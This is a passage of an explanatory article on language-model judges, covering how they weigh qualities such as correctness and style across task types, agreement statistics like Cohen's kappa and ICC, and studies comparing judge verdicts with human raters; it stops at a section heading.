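# What language-model judges mean by "better" in different kinds of task

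## How a judge reaches a verdict, and what a single standard would be

A language-model judge is a language model, of the kind that runs a chat assistant, that a researcher or developer prompts to compare or score answers from other models or from people. The judge receives a question with one or more answers and returns a verdict, which may be "A is better", "B is better", "tie", or a score. Researchers and developers use this method because open-ended answers are hard to mark. No short program can mark a travel article the way it can check a sum, and people need time and must be paid to read thousands of pairs of answers.

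*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much later work. It compared the verdicts of GPT-4 and two other models with those of people. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, scientific knowledge, and the humanities and social sciences. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

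One MT-Bench question calls for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and another calls for the value of a given cubic function at 2. Good answers to the two have very little in common, yet the judge returns the same word, "better", for both. The word might stand for a single standard, meaning one set of qualities with one set of weights, for a different standard in each kind of task, or for no stable standard at all.

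### The formats and the default prompt

Judges work in three main formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it, on a scale of 1 to 10 in MT-Bench. In reference-guided grading, which can be combined with either of the other formats, the prompt also includes a solution for the judge to check answers against.

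Comparing every model with every other soon becomes impractical, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Grading needs only one verdict per answer, but a mark out of ten may hide a small difference between two good answers. Zheng and colleagues also expected marks to shift more than comparisons do when a researcher replaces the judge model.

The default prompt for comparisons in "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tells the judge to be impartial and to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. It asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation before its verdict and disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

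The list only partly defines "better". It begins with "such as", so other qualities may count too. Helpfulness is nearly a synonym for "better" and overlaps with the five qualities that follow. A judge that rewards level of detail will often reward length, which the same prompt forbids. Most importantly, the list gives no weights, so the judge has to work out for itself that creativity matters little compared with accuracy when the task is to evaluate a cubic at 2. The list also omits harmlessness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety and suggested that others could cover it by changing the prompt.

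*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) calls a judge's bias explicit when it comes from the instructions, and implicit when the judge brings it to the task independently of the instructions or against them. "Bias" is a neutral term here, since any choice between two texts requires some preference. The MT-Bench prompt names some of the qualities to consider but doesn't say how to weigh them, so the choice of qualities is partly explicit and the weighting is implicit.

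For mathematics and reasoning, however, MT-Bench uses different prompts, which drop the six factors and tell the judge to consider "correctness and helpfulness". One version has the judge solve the problem step by step before comparing the answers, and another supplies a reference solution. So the best-known judging procedure has never used one written standard for every task, evidently on the assumption that solutions and blog posts call for different criteria. These prompts don't show whether a judge would change its criteria without being told to.

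Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 "has a relatively stable internal rubric" because its single marks, its direct comparisons and human votes matched well. To check the single marks against the comparisons, they treated the answer with the higher mark as the winner. The two methods agreed on 95% to 97% of MT-Bench pairs where neither produced a tie, but on 70% when ties were included, so much of the stability lies in the pairs with a clear winner. The test also does not show that GPT-4 uses a single standard across tasks. A judge that used one standard for essays and a very different one for proofs would pass easily, provided that it used the same standard for each kind of task in both formats.

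### What people do with verdicts

Most readers see verdicts combined into a leaderboard ranking. Arena-Hard-Auto, a widely used benchmark, is one example. As Feuer and colleagues describe it, the judge first writes its own answer to each of 500 questions. It then uses a five-point scale to compare the tested model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model, originally a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, which yields 1,000 verdicts per model. A program then fits the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from their match results. It gives each competitor a strength, and the log-odds that one beats another equal the difference between their strengths.

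Each AI model thus gets one score for all its essays, programs and proofs. Developers cite these scores as evidence that a new training method improves reasoning or accuracy, or reduces harm. Feuer and colleagues object that this assumes without proof that a score built from many unexplained preferences can measure all these qualities at once. In their tests, a small fine-tuned model outranked GPT-4, and they attribute its success to verbose, didactic and blandly polite replies to every prompt.

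Developers also use verdicts to train models. A developer can have a model answer the same prompt twice, let a judge pick the better answer, and train the model to produce more answers like it. The developer can also collect many verdicts and use them to train a reward model, which is a second model that scores new answers without written instructions. The weight a judge gives each quality matters more in training than on a leaderboard, because slightly overrating a confident tone will misplace a few models in a ranking but can teach a model in training to sound confident about everything.

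### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test a judge by its agreement with people, meaning the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues define agreement between two groups as the probability that randomly chosen members, one from each group, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. This definition allows for disagreement among people.

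An agreement percentage means little unless we know how often raters would agree by guessing. Two raters who guess evenly among three verdicts agree a third of the time. If the researcher discards ties, they agree half the time. Discarding ties also removes many of the closest pairs. Both effects make the judge look better, so a figure without ties isn't comparable to one that includes them.

Even one half is the right baseline only when both verdicts are equally common. Cohen's kappa corrects for the actual mix. Let p be the observed agreement and e the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label:

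κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of items and each uses the two labels equally often. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If they still agree on 85% of items but each gives the first label to 90% of them, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

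Suppose a person and a judge each label 200 replies to risky requests as acceptable or unacceptable. With an even split, the person marks 100 replies unacceptable and the judge agrees on 85 of them. With the 90/10 split, the person marks 20 unacceptable and the judge agrees on 5. Overall agreement is 85% in both cases, but in the second the judge misses three quarters of the replies the person objected to. Task categories differ a good deal in how evenly their labels are split, so judges with equal percentages in two categories may differ greatly in quality.

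Kappa can also mislead when the verdicts are comparisons. If the researcher shuffles which answer comes first, "A" and "B" each win about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.50 however strongly the raters favour one model. Suppose two raters each choose the stronger of two models 90% of the time, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of pairs, and kappa calculated on the labels "A" and "B" is a respectable 0.64. If the researcher relabels the same verdicts "stronger model" and "weaker model", kappa falls to zero. The raters agreed so often only because they both favoured the same model, not because they judged particular answers alike.

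### A simple model of the verdict

Two raters can also agree for different reasons. If one answer is both more correct and better written, a rater who looks only for correctness and a rater who looks only for style will choose the same one. Writing the verdict as a sum helps separate the possible reasons. The sum is a simplification and is not meant to describe the computation inside a language model.

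Let P be the probability that the judge picks answer A when a tie is not allowed. The odds are P / (1 − P), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: zero for an even chance, positive when A is the favourite, negative when B is. Then:

log-odds of A = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + position + length + authorship

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one quality, as the judge perceives it, and is positive when A has more of that quality. The perceived difference is whatever part of the real difference affects the verdict. Each w is the weight of that quality in the task at hand. The last three terms cover what should not matter: the answer's position in the prompt, extra length that adds nothing, and which model wrote it. The judge's standard is the set of qualities and their weights. The judge's power of detection is how each perceived difference relates to the real one.

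Suppose answer A is more correct by one unit, answer B has better style by one unit, and the last three terms are zero. A judge that gives correctness a weight of 2 and style a weight of 0.5 has log-odds of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for A, which is a probability of 0.82. Reversing the weights is a real change of standard, and it changes the log-odds to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18.

Suppose the weights are back at 2 and 0.5, but the judge perceives only 0.2 of the gap in correctness, perhaps because the error is deep in a long derivation. The log-odds are then 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the probability of A is 0.475. The verdict flips by a narrow margin, although the standard is unchanged. With these weights, the verdict flips whenever the judge perceives less than a quarter of the gap.

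The verdict alone does not distinguish this judge from one that sees the whole error but gives correctness a weight of only 0.4, because the two factors are multiplied. The two problems have different remedies. If a judge undervalues correctness, the developer can rewrite the criteria. If it cannot find the errors, stronger wording about correctness will not help much, and the developer needs a reference solution, a program that runs the tests, or a more capable judge.

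An example from Zheng and colleagues shows poor detection almost in isolation. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One answer gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 chose the second as correct, explaining that 100, 90 and 90 add up to 295. When asked the same question without the answers, it gave 280, so seeing them had caused its arithmetic error. Its explanation was only about correctness, so a low weight on correctness is unlikely to explain its choice.

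They then tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer right. With the default prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written earlier without seeing the answers. The drop from 14 to 6 follows two changes, because the second prompt also replaces the default's six general factors with "correctness and helpfulness". The second and third prompts state the same criteria and differ mainly in the reference solution. Twenty trials with a model from 2023 are not enough to establish the size of either effect, but the design shows how easily an experimenter can change both the criteria and the judge's ability to detect errors at the same time.

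The third reason a verdict can depend on different qualities in different tasks is that the size of the differences between answers varies, even when the judge's weights and its ability to detect each quality stay the same. Two essays may both be free of factual errors, in which case style decides the verdict even for a judge that gives correctness a weight of 2. Solutions to hard problems differ greatly in correctness, so the same judge will seem to consider little besides correctness. Comparing weights across tasks therefore requires holding the size of the differences constant, or at least measuring it. This is difficult because nobody has defined a unit of correctness that means the same for a proof and for travel advice.

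The ratio between weights is safer to compare. Halving both weights in the example, to 1 and 0.25, lowers the probability of A from 0.82 to 0.68. The judge becomes less decisive but still trades style against correctness at the same rate.

The irrelevant terms affect the verdict most when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose the answer shown first gets a bonus of 0.3. If the qualities favour A by 1.5, A wins with probability 0.86 when shown first and 0.77 when shown second, so the order hardly matters. If they favour B by 0.1, A's probability of winning is 0.55 when shown first and 0.40 when shown second, so the likelier winner depends on the order. A judge may therefore favour the first answer more in one task category than in another only because that category has more close pairs. Zheng and colleagues dealt with the order effect by running each comparison in both orders and counting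 a win only when the same answer won twice.

The same arithmetic shows that when a judge's standard varies by task, a benchmark's designer can determine which model wins by choosing the mix of tasks. Suppose one model is always more correct by one unit and its rival always has better style by one unit. Suppose also that the judge gives correctness a weight of 2 and style a weight of 0.5 on mathematics, and the reverse on stories. The first model then wins 82% of the mathematics comparisons and 18% of the story comparisons. The two models tie on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but the first wins 69% of the time on one with four mathematics questions for every story.

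A weighted sum also leaves out how qualities affect one another. It gives elegance the same value in a sound proof as in one with a false step, although most mathematicians would say that elegance counts for nothing in the second. Harmfulness may rule out an answer no matter how clear it is. Qualities are also correlated in real answers. Deeper replies are usually longer, so a researcher who sees only finished answers may be unable to separate the effect of depth from that of length. Where these effects are strong, a weight is at best an average over the cases in the data.

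### Three readings of "better"

On the simplest reading, the judge applies one list of qualities, with one set of weights, to every task. Its verdicts can still depend on correctness in mathematics and on style in fiction, for the reasons above. A researcher who had estimated the weights from pairs of essays would need only to know how large the differences between two programs were, and how well the judge could detect them, to predict its verdict on the programs. A given gain in style should make up for the same loss in correctness in both tasks.

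Feuer and colleagues report a result that seems to support this reading. When they replaced Arena-Hard-Auto's carefully filtered questions with questions from popular non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of the models barely changed. They infer that the scores depend only modestly on the field of knowledge. But the ranking could stay the same even if the standard changed, because a model that beats its rivals on every quality comes first whatever positive weight each quality is given. They also suspect that using the same criteria for every task would tend to favour style. That is plausible, since any two texts can be compared on style, while a poem offers little to mark as correct or incorrect.

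A single set of weights is in any case a strange ideal. Moral philosophers of the 1950s argued over a similar problem, because people call knives, stomachs and actions "good" on different grounds. R. M. Hare separated the meaning of "good" from the criteria for applying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held in *The Language of Morals* that calling something a good F prescribes it to someone choosing an F, and that where people have agreed standards for Fs, the phrase also comes to describe the thing as meeting them. *Commending and Choosing*, a chapter of that book (Hare, 1952), explains commending as making known a standard for a whole class of objects. The standard differs between classes, but the act of commending is the same. *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, on the website Moral Apologetics, says the distinction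 mattered to Hare because he wanted people of different cultures and generations to be able to discuss moral questions. If "good" meant each speaker's own criteria, they would be talking about different things.

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach reached a similar result through grammar. A person can learn that a distant object is a red car if he sees that it is red and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. But nobody can learn that it is a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car", because the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it describes, as the meaning of "big" does in "big flea".

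Geach rejected the view, then common at Oxford, that "good" is mainly used to commend. Someone who calls a man a good burglar is describing him, not recommending anything. The Oxford philosophers had argued that because a good knife and a good stomach have different features, the uses of "good" can only have the act of commending in common. Geach replied by comparing "good" to "square of". No single multiplier turns every number into its square, because 2 has to be doubled and 3 has to be trebled. "Square of" is still not ambiguous on that account, and a number's square is fixed once the number is known.

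The second reading of "better" works this way. The judge has one general aim, such as serving the person who asked, and the task determines the weight of each quality. Creativity counts for a story and for almost nothing in a sum. On this reading, weights should differ between categories, so a difference alone doesn't show that the judge is inconsistent. The weights should also be steady within a category, shift in a direction that the task's purpose explains, and shift again when the purpose changes. For example, plain words should gain weight if a user explains that a short story is for a child who is learning to read, but no weights should change if the user changes only the main character's name.

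The comparison with squares works best when the noun supplies a standard, as "proof" does for mathematicians. Geach thought that words such as "thing" and "event" were too empty to supply any standard of goodness, and "response", the noun in the MT-Bench prompt, is nearly as empty. The judge has to work out from the question what a good response would be. When someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a good response could be a safety warning, a chemistry lesson or a refusal. Two judges that interpret "response" differently will reach different verdicts, even if each is consistent.

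On the third reading, the weights vary for no defensible reason. They may differ between two tasks with the same purpose, between two wordings of one prompt, or between two pairs of answers to a single question, which is called situational preference. If this reading is right, weights estimated from one half of a category will do badly on the other half, even after allowing for chance and poor detection. Cycles are also possible, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the judge perceives each answer the same way in every pair, fixed weights cannot produce a cycle except through chance or the irrelevant terms. Feuer and colleagues remark that pairwise preferences over texts are not transitive, meaning that such cycles occur.

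A reason separates the second reading from the third, and judges produce reasons easily. Zheng and colleagues print two explanations that GPT-4 wrote for the same pair of answers about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order. Both times, GPT-4 preferred the answer shown first and called it more detailed, citing its advice on dress and language in one case and on forms of address and eye contact in the other. Both explanations are sensible and appeal to a quality that the prompt lists, so either one, read alone, would look like evidence of a settled standard. A reason can count as such evidence only if it also predicts the judge's verdict when the order changes, and on the next pair.

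## How agreement with people varies by task, and what that shows

A judge's explanations are weak evidence of its standard, so researchers usually count how often its verdicts match people's. Several things besides the standard can raise or lower that agreement. High agreement on mathematics and low agreement on stories therefore don't, on their own, show that the judge applies the same standard as people to proofs but a different one to stories.

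### What the breakdowns show

The best-known comparison is the 2023 experiment behind MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer all 80 questions, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chat assistant. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers under nearly the same instructions as the GPT-4 judge and cast about 3,000 votes. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes, and people agreed with one another on 81%. When the researchers included ties, and also counted GPT-4 verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as ties, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

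The paper also splits the non-tied votes by pair of models. Agreement was about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs and nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The judge, the prompt and the pool of voters were the same throughout, so the difference of almost 30 points was associated only with how evenly matched the models were. For the eight task categories, the paper reports the models' win rates, which don't show whether GPT-4 judged essays as well as it judged math problems.

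*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, with models that are now about two years old. Its collection, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 existing datasets in which people had labelled or scored more than 70,000 items. The 11 models received the same instructions as those people, where the originals survived. On the datasets with labels, GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.84 on ordinary tests of instruction following to −0.24, worse than chance, on one set of safety labels. It was 0.58 on an adversarial version of the instruction-following test. No model was the best judge of everything. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on verbosity and linguistic acceptability, while two open models from Mistral did best on coherence and consistency.

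*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), a smaller and more recent study, breaks agreement down by task category. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions, 20 in each of five categories. Nine people and two judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. Both judge models were released in 2024 and are small enough to run on a local computer. They applied one rubric to every category, covering correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity and coherence, and any constraints on the writing. The table gives the correlation between each judge model's scores and the average human score, and the model's average error in points.

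| Category | Correlation, LLaMA-3-8B | Correlation, Qwen2.5-7B | Error, LLaMA-3-8B | Error, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 | 24.6 | 16.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 | 36.0 | 17.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 | 25.5 | 18.3 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 | 26.6 | 21.7 |

Both judges' scores matched people's best on factual knowledge and poorly on reasoning and writing. Mathematics was the worst category for LLaMA and the second best for Qwen, although both scored the same answers with the same rubric. Qwen may be better at mathematics, which would be a difference in detection, but Tiwari did not test this. Random variation in the judges' scores probably did not cause the low correlations. Each judge scored every answer three times, and LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers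 and Qwen for 92.3%.

With only 60 answers per category, the smaller differences between categories are unreliable. LLaMA's approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation is −0.23 to 0.28 in mathematics and −0.10 to 0.39 in writing, so we can't tell which category it did worse in. The intervals should probably be wider, because there were three answers to each question. For both judges, the lead of factual knowledge over writing is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

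*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement separately for each quality judged within one task, writing research proposals. The paper introduces InsightAgents, a program in which several instances of a language model debate an idea and draft a proposal, and compares it with three rival programs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 judged each pair of proposals separately on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness. Two researchers in natural language processing ranked the same proposals for ten topics, which gave 150 comparisons between InsightAgents and a rival. Sol gave exactly the same verdict as a researcher in 63.7% of cases, and Opus did so in 65.0%. The researchers matched each other in 44.0% of cases, and the judges matched each other in 82.0%. Agreement between researchers and judges ranged from about 50% on clarity to between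 73% and 78% on novelty, so agreement can vary by more than 20 points within a single task.

### Why agreement can vary when the standard does not

In a category full of pairs of answers that are close in quality, agreement will be low even between two raters with the same standard. Suppose a judge and a person share a standard and perceive the same differences, but each adds some independent randomness to their choice. If the log-odds of choosing answer A are 0.5 for both, each picks A with probability 0.62, and they agree 53% of the time. If the log-odds are 3, each picks A with probability 0.95, and they agree 91% of the time.

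The categories in which two models are closely matched differ from one pair of models to another. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-3.5 won 50.9% of its writing comparisons and the smaller Vicuna-13B won 39.7%, a difference of 11 points. In mathematics they won 63.8% and 18.0%, a difference of 46 points, so a judge can more easily tell them apart there. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were only 2 points apart in mathematics and 24 points apart in scientific knowledge. These figures are averages over all opponents, so they only roughly indicate the gap between two particular models, but they show that a category has no fixed difficulty for a judge. A category's agreement figure may change when different models are compared, even if the judge stays the same.

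Disagreement among people limits how often a judge can agree with them. If nine people in ten prefer answer A, a judge can do no better than pick A, which matches a randomly chosen person 90% of the time. Two randomly chosen people match each other only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by siding with the majority. In their data, which are close to this example, a person's vote matched another person's 81% of the time and the majority's 90% of the time, leaving out ties. They treat 90% as the upper bound for GPT-4, which matched the majority 85% of the time. That is above the 81% agreement between people but below the typical voter's 90% agreement with the majority. The latter comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4 because each voter's own vote counts toward the majority.

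How often a judge can agree with people depends on how often people agree with each other, so the ceiling varies by task. If people split 70 to 30 over pairs of stories and 95 to 5 over pairs of proofs, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will match 70% of individual verdicts on stories and 95% on proofs. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated such ceilings for some of their datasets by comparing single raters with the combined verdict of all raters. GPT-4o came close to the ceiling on one dataset of summaries, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.74, but fell far below it on labels for a set of conversations, with 0.05 against 0.58. They conclude that how difficult the tasks are for people doesn't fully account for the variation. Difficulty is an even less likely explanation for Tiwari's low correlations, since his nine annotators' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 across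 all the answers.

A human vote is also less firm than a percentage suggests. When someone's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original disagreement was thus over points on which the voter had no strong view, though some people may have abandoned sound judgments because the explanation was fluent. Agreement also depends on who the raters are. On graded scores, every model in JUDGE-BENCH correlated better with non-experts than with experts. If students check the judging of essays and professional programmers check the judging of code, a difference in agreement between the two tasks could come from the choice of raters.

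Ties complicate all these figures. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one of the two researchers called 30% to 83% of pairs a tie, depending on the quality being judged, while the other researcher and both judges never went above 17%. On clarity, the researchers gave the same verdict only 20% of the time, but they never preferred opposite proposals. Ma and colleagues therefore also measure how often two raters avoid contradicting each other, counting a tie as compatible with any verdict. By that measure the researchers scored 90.0% with each other, 90.0% with Sol and 92.7% with Opus. This makes the researchers look more consistent, but the measure is too generous on its own, because a rater who called every pair a tie would score 100%.

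Excluding ties can make a weaker judge look almost as good as a stronger one, because it removes more of the pairs that the weaker judge couldn't decide. On a sample of about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 87% of the time and an early version of Claude 84%, with ties excluded. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 53%. Claude's verdicts changed more often with the order of the answers, and each changed verdict counted as a tie. As a result, Claude's 84% is based on only 48% of the votes, while GPT-4's 87% is based on 63%.

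Skewed labels raise the agreement expected by chance, which can make a judge's raw agreement look better in one category than in another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared the verdicts of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with those of three annotators for each of two Reddit forums, using 60 pairs of answers per forum. On cooking questions, excluding ties, the judge agreed with one annotator 75.0% of the time and with another 80.0%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was higher for the first annotator (0.48) than for the second (0.30). These figures imply chance agreement of about 52% for the first and 71% for the second. The second figure suggests skewed labels, though the paper doesn't report how the labels were distributed. With at most 60 pairs, the difference between 75% and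 80% could also be due to chance.

When raters compared research proposals on novelty, none preferred a rival to InsightAgents in more than 7% of comparisons, whereas on feasibility they preferred a rival in 13% to 43%. Part of the agreement on novelty therefore comes from InsightAgents winning nearly every time, just as two raters can agree because both favour the stronger model. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems that judges and researchers recognise novelty in the same way.

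When raters give scores, a narrow range does similar damage in the other direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 25 items from each of six benchmarks. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which in simplified form is

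ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from disagreement)

Suppose the disagreement between raters has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, which is a variance of 100. If the true quality of the items has a standard deviation of 30 points, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.90. If the items are more alike, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the ICC falls to 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.50, even though the raters disagree by the same amount. An ordinary correlation also falls when the items are more alike.

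Using a scale of 0 to 5, Li and colleagues found an ICC between people and models of 0.862 for ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic and harmless statements, and 0.517 for MT-Bench. The average distance between people's and models' scores was 13.0% of the scale on ToxiGen and 8.5% on MT-Bench. MT-Bench had the lowest ICC of the six benchmarks but also the smallest average distance. Scores that lie close together would explain this, because a narrow spread lowers the ICC even when people and models differ by little. When the researchers pooled all six benchmarks, the scores were more spread out and the ICC was 0.853, even though three of the six had values below 0.60. In the table above, Qwen likewise has its smallest error on instruction following, where its correlation with people is only 0.154.

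But a narrow range can't fully explain the MT-Bench results. The human scores varied enough for the average of the 12 students to have a reliability of 0.899, compared with 0.632 for the average of the six models. More raters make an average more reliable, but by the standard formula six students would still have reached about 0.82. The models disagreed about answers that people could rank fairly consistently. They may have had different standards or noticed different things.

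Agreement also depends on the rating scale. Every rater scored every item three times, from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and could use fractions, so the shorter scales were no coarser than the longer ones. The pooled ICC was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively, whereas it would have stayed the same if raters had only stretched the same opinion over a longer scale. It varied more within single benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common misconceptions, it was 0.565 on the 0 to 5 scale and 0.404 on the 0 to 10 scale. Agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale for MT-Bench and on the 0 to 100 scale for a test of sentence similarity. These rankings are uncertain because each benchmark had only 25 items, but they are a good reason not to compare agreement on essays marked out of 10 with agreement on programs marked out of 5.

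### Equal agreement, different standards

Equal rates of agreement with people also don't show that two judges apply the same standard. If each judge matches the same human votes on 85% of pairs, and ties are not allowed, the two can disagree with each other on up to 30% of pairs. They reach 30% when they differ from the votes on entirely different pairs.

In the comparison of research proposals, for example, a developer choosing the clearer program would get opposite answers from two judges, Sol and Opus, that agree with people almost equally often. On clarity, each judge matched the two researchers about half the time, and over all five qualities their rates of agreement with the researchers were within two points of each other. Ma and colleagues also ran the judges on 100 topics without human raters, giving both the same prompt, which defined clarity. Sol preferred the clarity of InsightAgents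 to that of a rival program, AI Scientist-v2, in 77.0% of comparisons, while Opus did so in 34.0%. In a second run, where InsightAgents drew on a different source of papers, the figures were 74.5% and 38.5%.

The judges may have interpreted clarity differently, since a detailed proposal can leave nothing vague and still be hard to follow. Opus was also somewhat inconsistent, reversing about a quarter of its clarity verdicts when the order of the proposals changed. But inconsistency pulls a judge's preferences towards 50%, so it can't by itself explain why one judge was well above 50% and the other well below. The human comparison couldn't settle which judge was right, because it included only 30 pairs for each quality, and one researcher called most of the clarity pairs ties.

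The weighted-sum model shows why collecting more votes would not necessarily reveal even a large difference between two judges' standards. Suppose one judge gives correctness a weight of 2 and style a weight of 0.5, and another does the reverse. When answer A leads by one unit on both qualities, the log-odds are 2.5 for both judges, and each picks A with probability 0.92. A benchmark made up of such pairs can't distinguish these judges, however large it is. Now suppose the benchmark also includes pairs in which A is more correct by one unit and B has better style by one unit, and that people split evenly over them. Each judge agrees with half of the votes on these added pairs whatever it chooses, so the two still have the same overall agreement rate, although they give opposite verdicts on about 70% of the added pairs.

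Comparing judges with each other adds some information but is hard to interpret. On the first part of the MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 and the early Claude each agreed with people on 85% of non-tied votes. If their disagreements with people had been unrelated, they would have agreed with each other about 75% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time, although this figure covers a somewhat different set of votes. The two judges must have disagreed with people largely on the same pairs. Perhaps the human votes on those pairs were careless or eccentric, and both judges were right. It is equally possible that the judges shared a standard that people did not.

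People and judges can also share a standard that better-informed people would reject, a risk that Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Karouzos and colleagues describe a model that learned its preferences from an engineering forum and was then given questions about cooking. When asked why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, it answered that they keep the bird from sticking and soak up fat that would otherwise run onto the bottom of the oven and smoke. Another model, trained on answers from both the engineering forum and a cooking forum before learning the same preferences, talked about stock and gravy. Automated judges often rated such replies about equally helpful. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the judge rewards a well-organised explanation and gives too little credit for answering as a cook would. Their human check was unlikely to expose this,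 because annotators answered the same question as the judge, which reply was more helpful, and did not need to know anything about cooking.

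## Inferring from its verdicts what a judge weighs in each task

A researcher who knows how the two answers in each pair differed can infer from many verdicts which qualities influenced the judge. Agreement rates can't show this. If a judge nearly always picks the answer with fewer errors, and picks the longer answer only half the time, it gives weight to errors but not to length. Usually several qualities differ at once. The researcher then applies logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to the differences and the verdicts to find the weights in the weighted-sum model that best predict the verdicts.

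Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that compared grading scales, did this separately for eleven kinds of request in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. Their study is therefore the most direct evidence on whether a judge's weights change with the task. Their main judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, so the specific weights are out of date, but later studies still use much the same method.

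### From votes to weights

Li and colleagues took conversations and votes from Chatbot Arena, then dropped ties and multi-turn conversations. They set aside 400 unsafe requests as one scenario and used a classifier to sort the rest into ten more. They sampled 820 conversations each for knowledge questions and for a miscellaneous category, and 400 for each of the other scenarios, for a total of 5,240.

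The visitors' votes served as the human verdicts. Thirty-two models then judged the same pairs. The prompt asked only which response better addressed the user's query and listed no qualities, so any weighting of qualities was implicit. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "A" and "B" as its next word, and averaged them over both orders of the responses to remove position bias.

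GPT-4-Turbo also rated the answers on most of 29 properties, usually from 0 to 3. Twenty-one were basic, such as clarity, friendliness, novelty and admitting limits. Five applied only to some requests, such as satisfying explicit constraints or correcting a mistake in the question. The last three were the absence of severe, moderate and minor errors, which GPT-4-Turbo judged with the help of a reference answer it wrote separately. A program measured length by counting words.

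For each property, a pair gets +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. One visitor wanted a plan for an afternoon and evening in Paris, with no museums and preferably vegan meals. The visitor preferred answer A, which was 102 words long. Answer B was 346 words long, included a museum, and twice sent the visitor to the same restaurant, which it wrongly called a vegan bakery. The pair gets +1 on eight properties: grammar, lack of repetition, clarity, meeting constraints, support for the visitor's stated preferences, and the absence of errors at each of the three levels. It gets −1 on rich information and on length, and 0 on the other nineteen.

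The regression then looks for weights α that fit the verdicts in one scenario:

P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each φ is the value, +1, 0 or −1, for one property. If A is ahead on a single property with a weight of 1.16 and level on everything else, the judge prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + 0.31), or 0.76. A weight of zero gives 0.50, and a negative weight, which means the judge dislikes the property, gives less than 0.50. Li and colleagues report every weight as such a probability.

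### The leading qualities in each scenario

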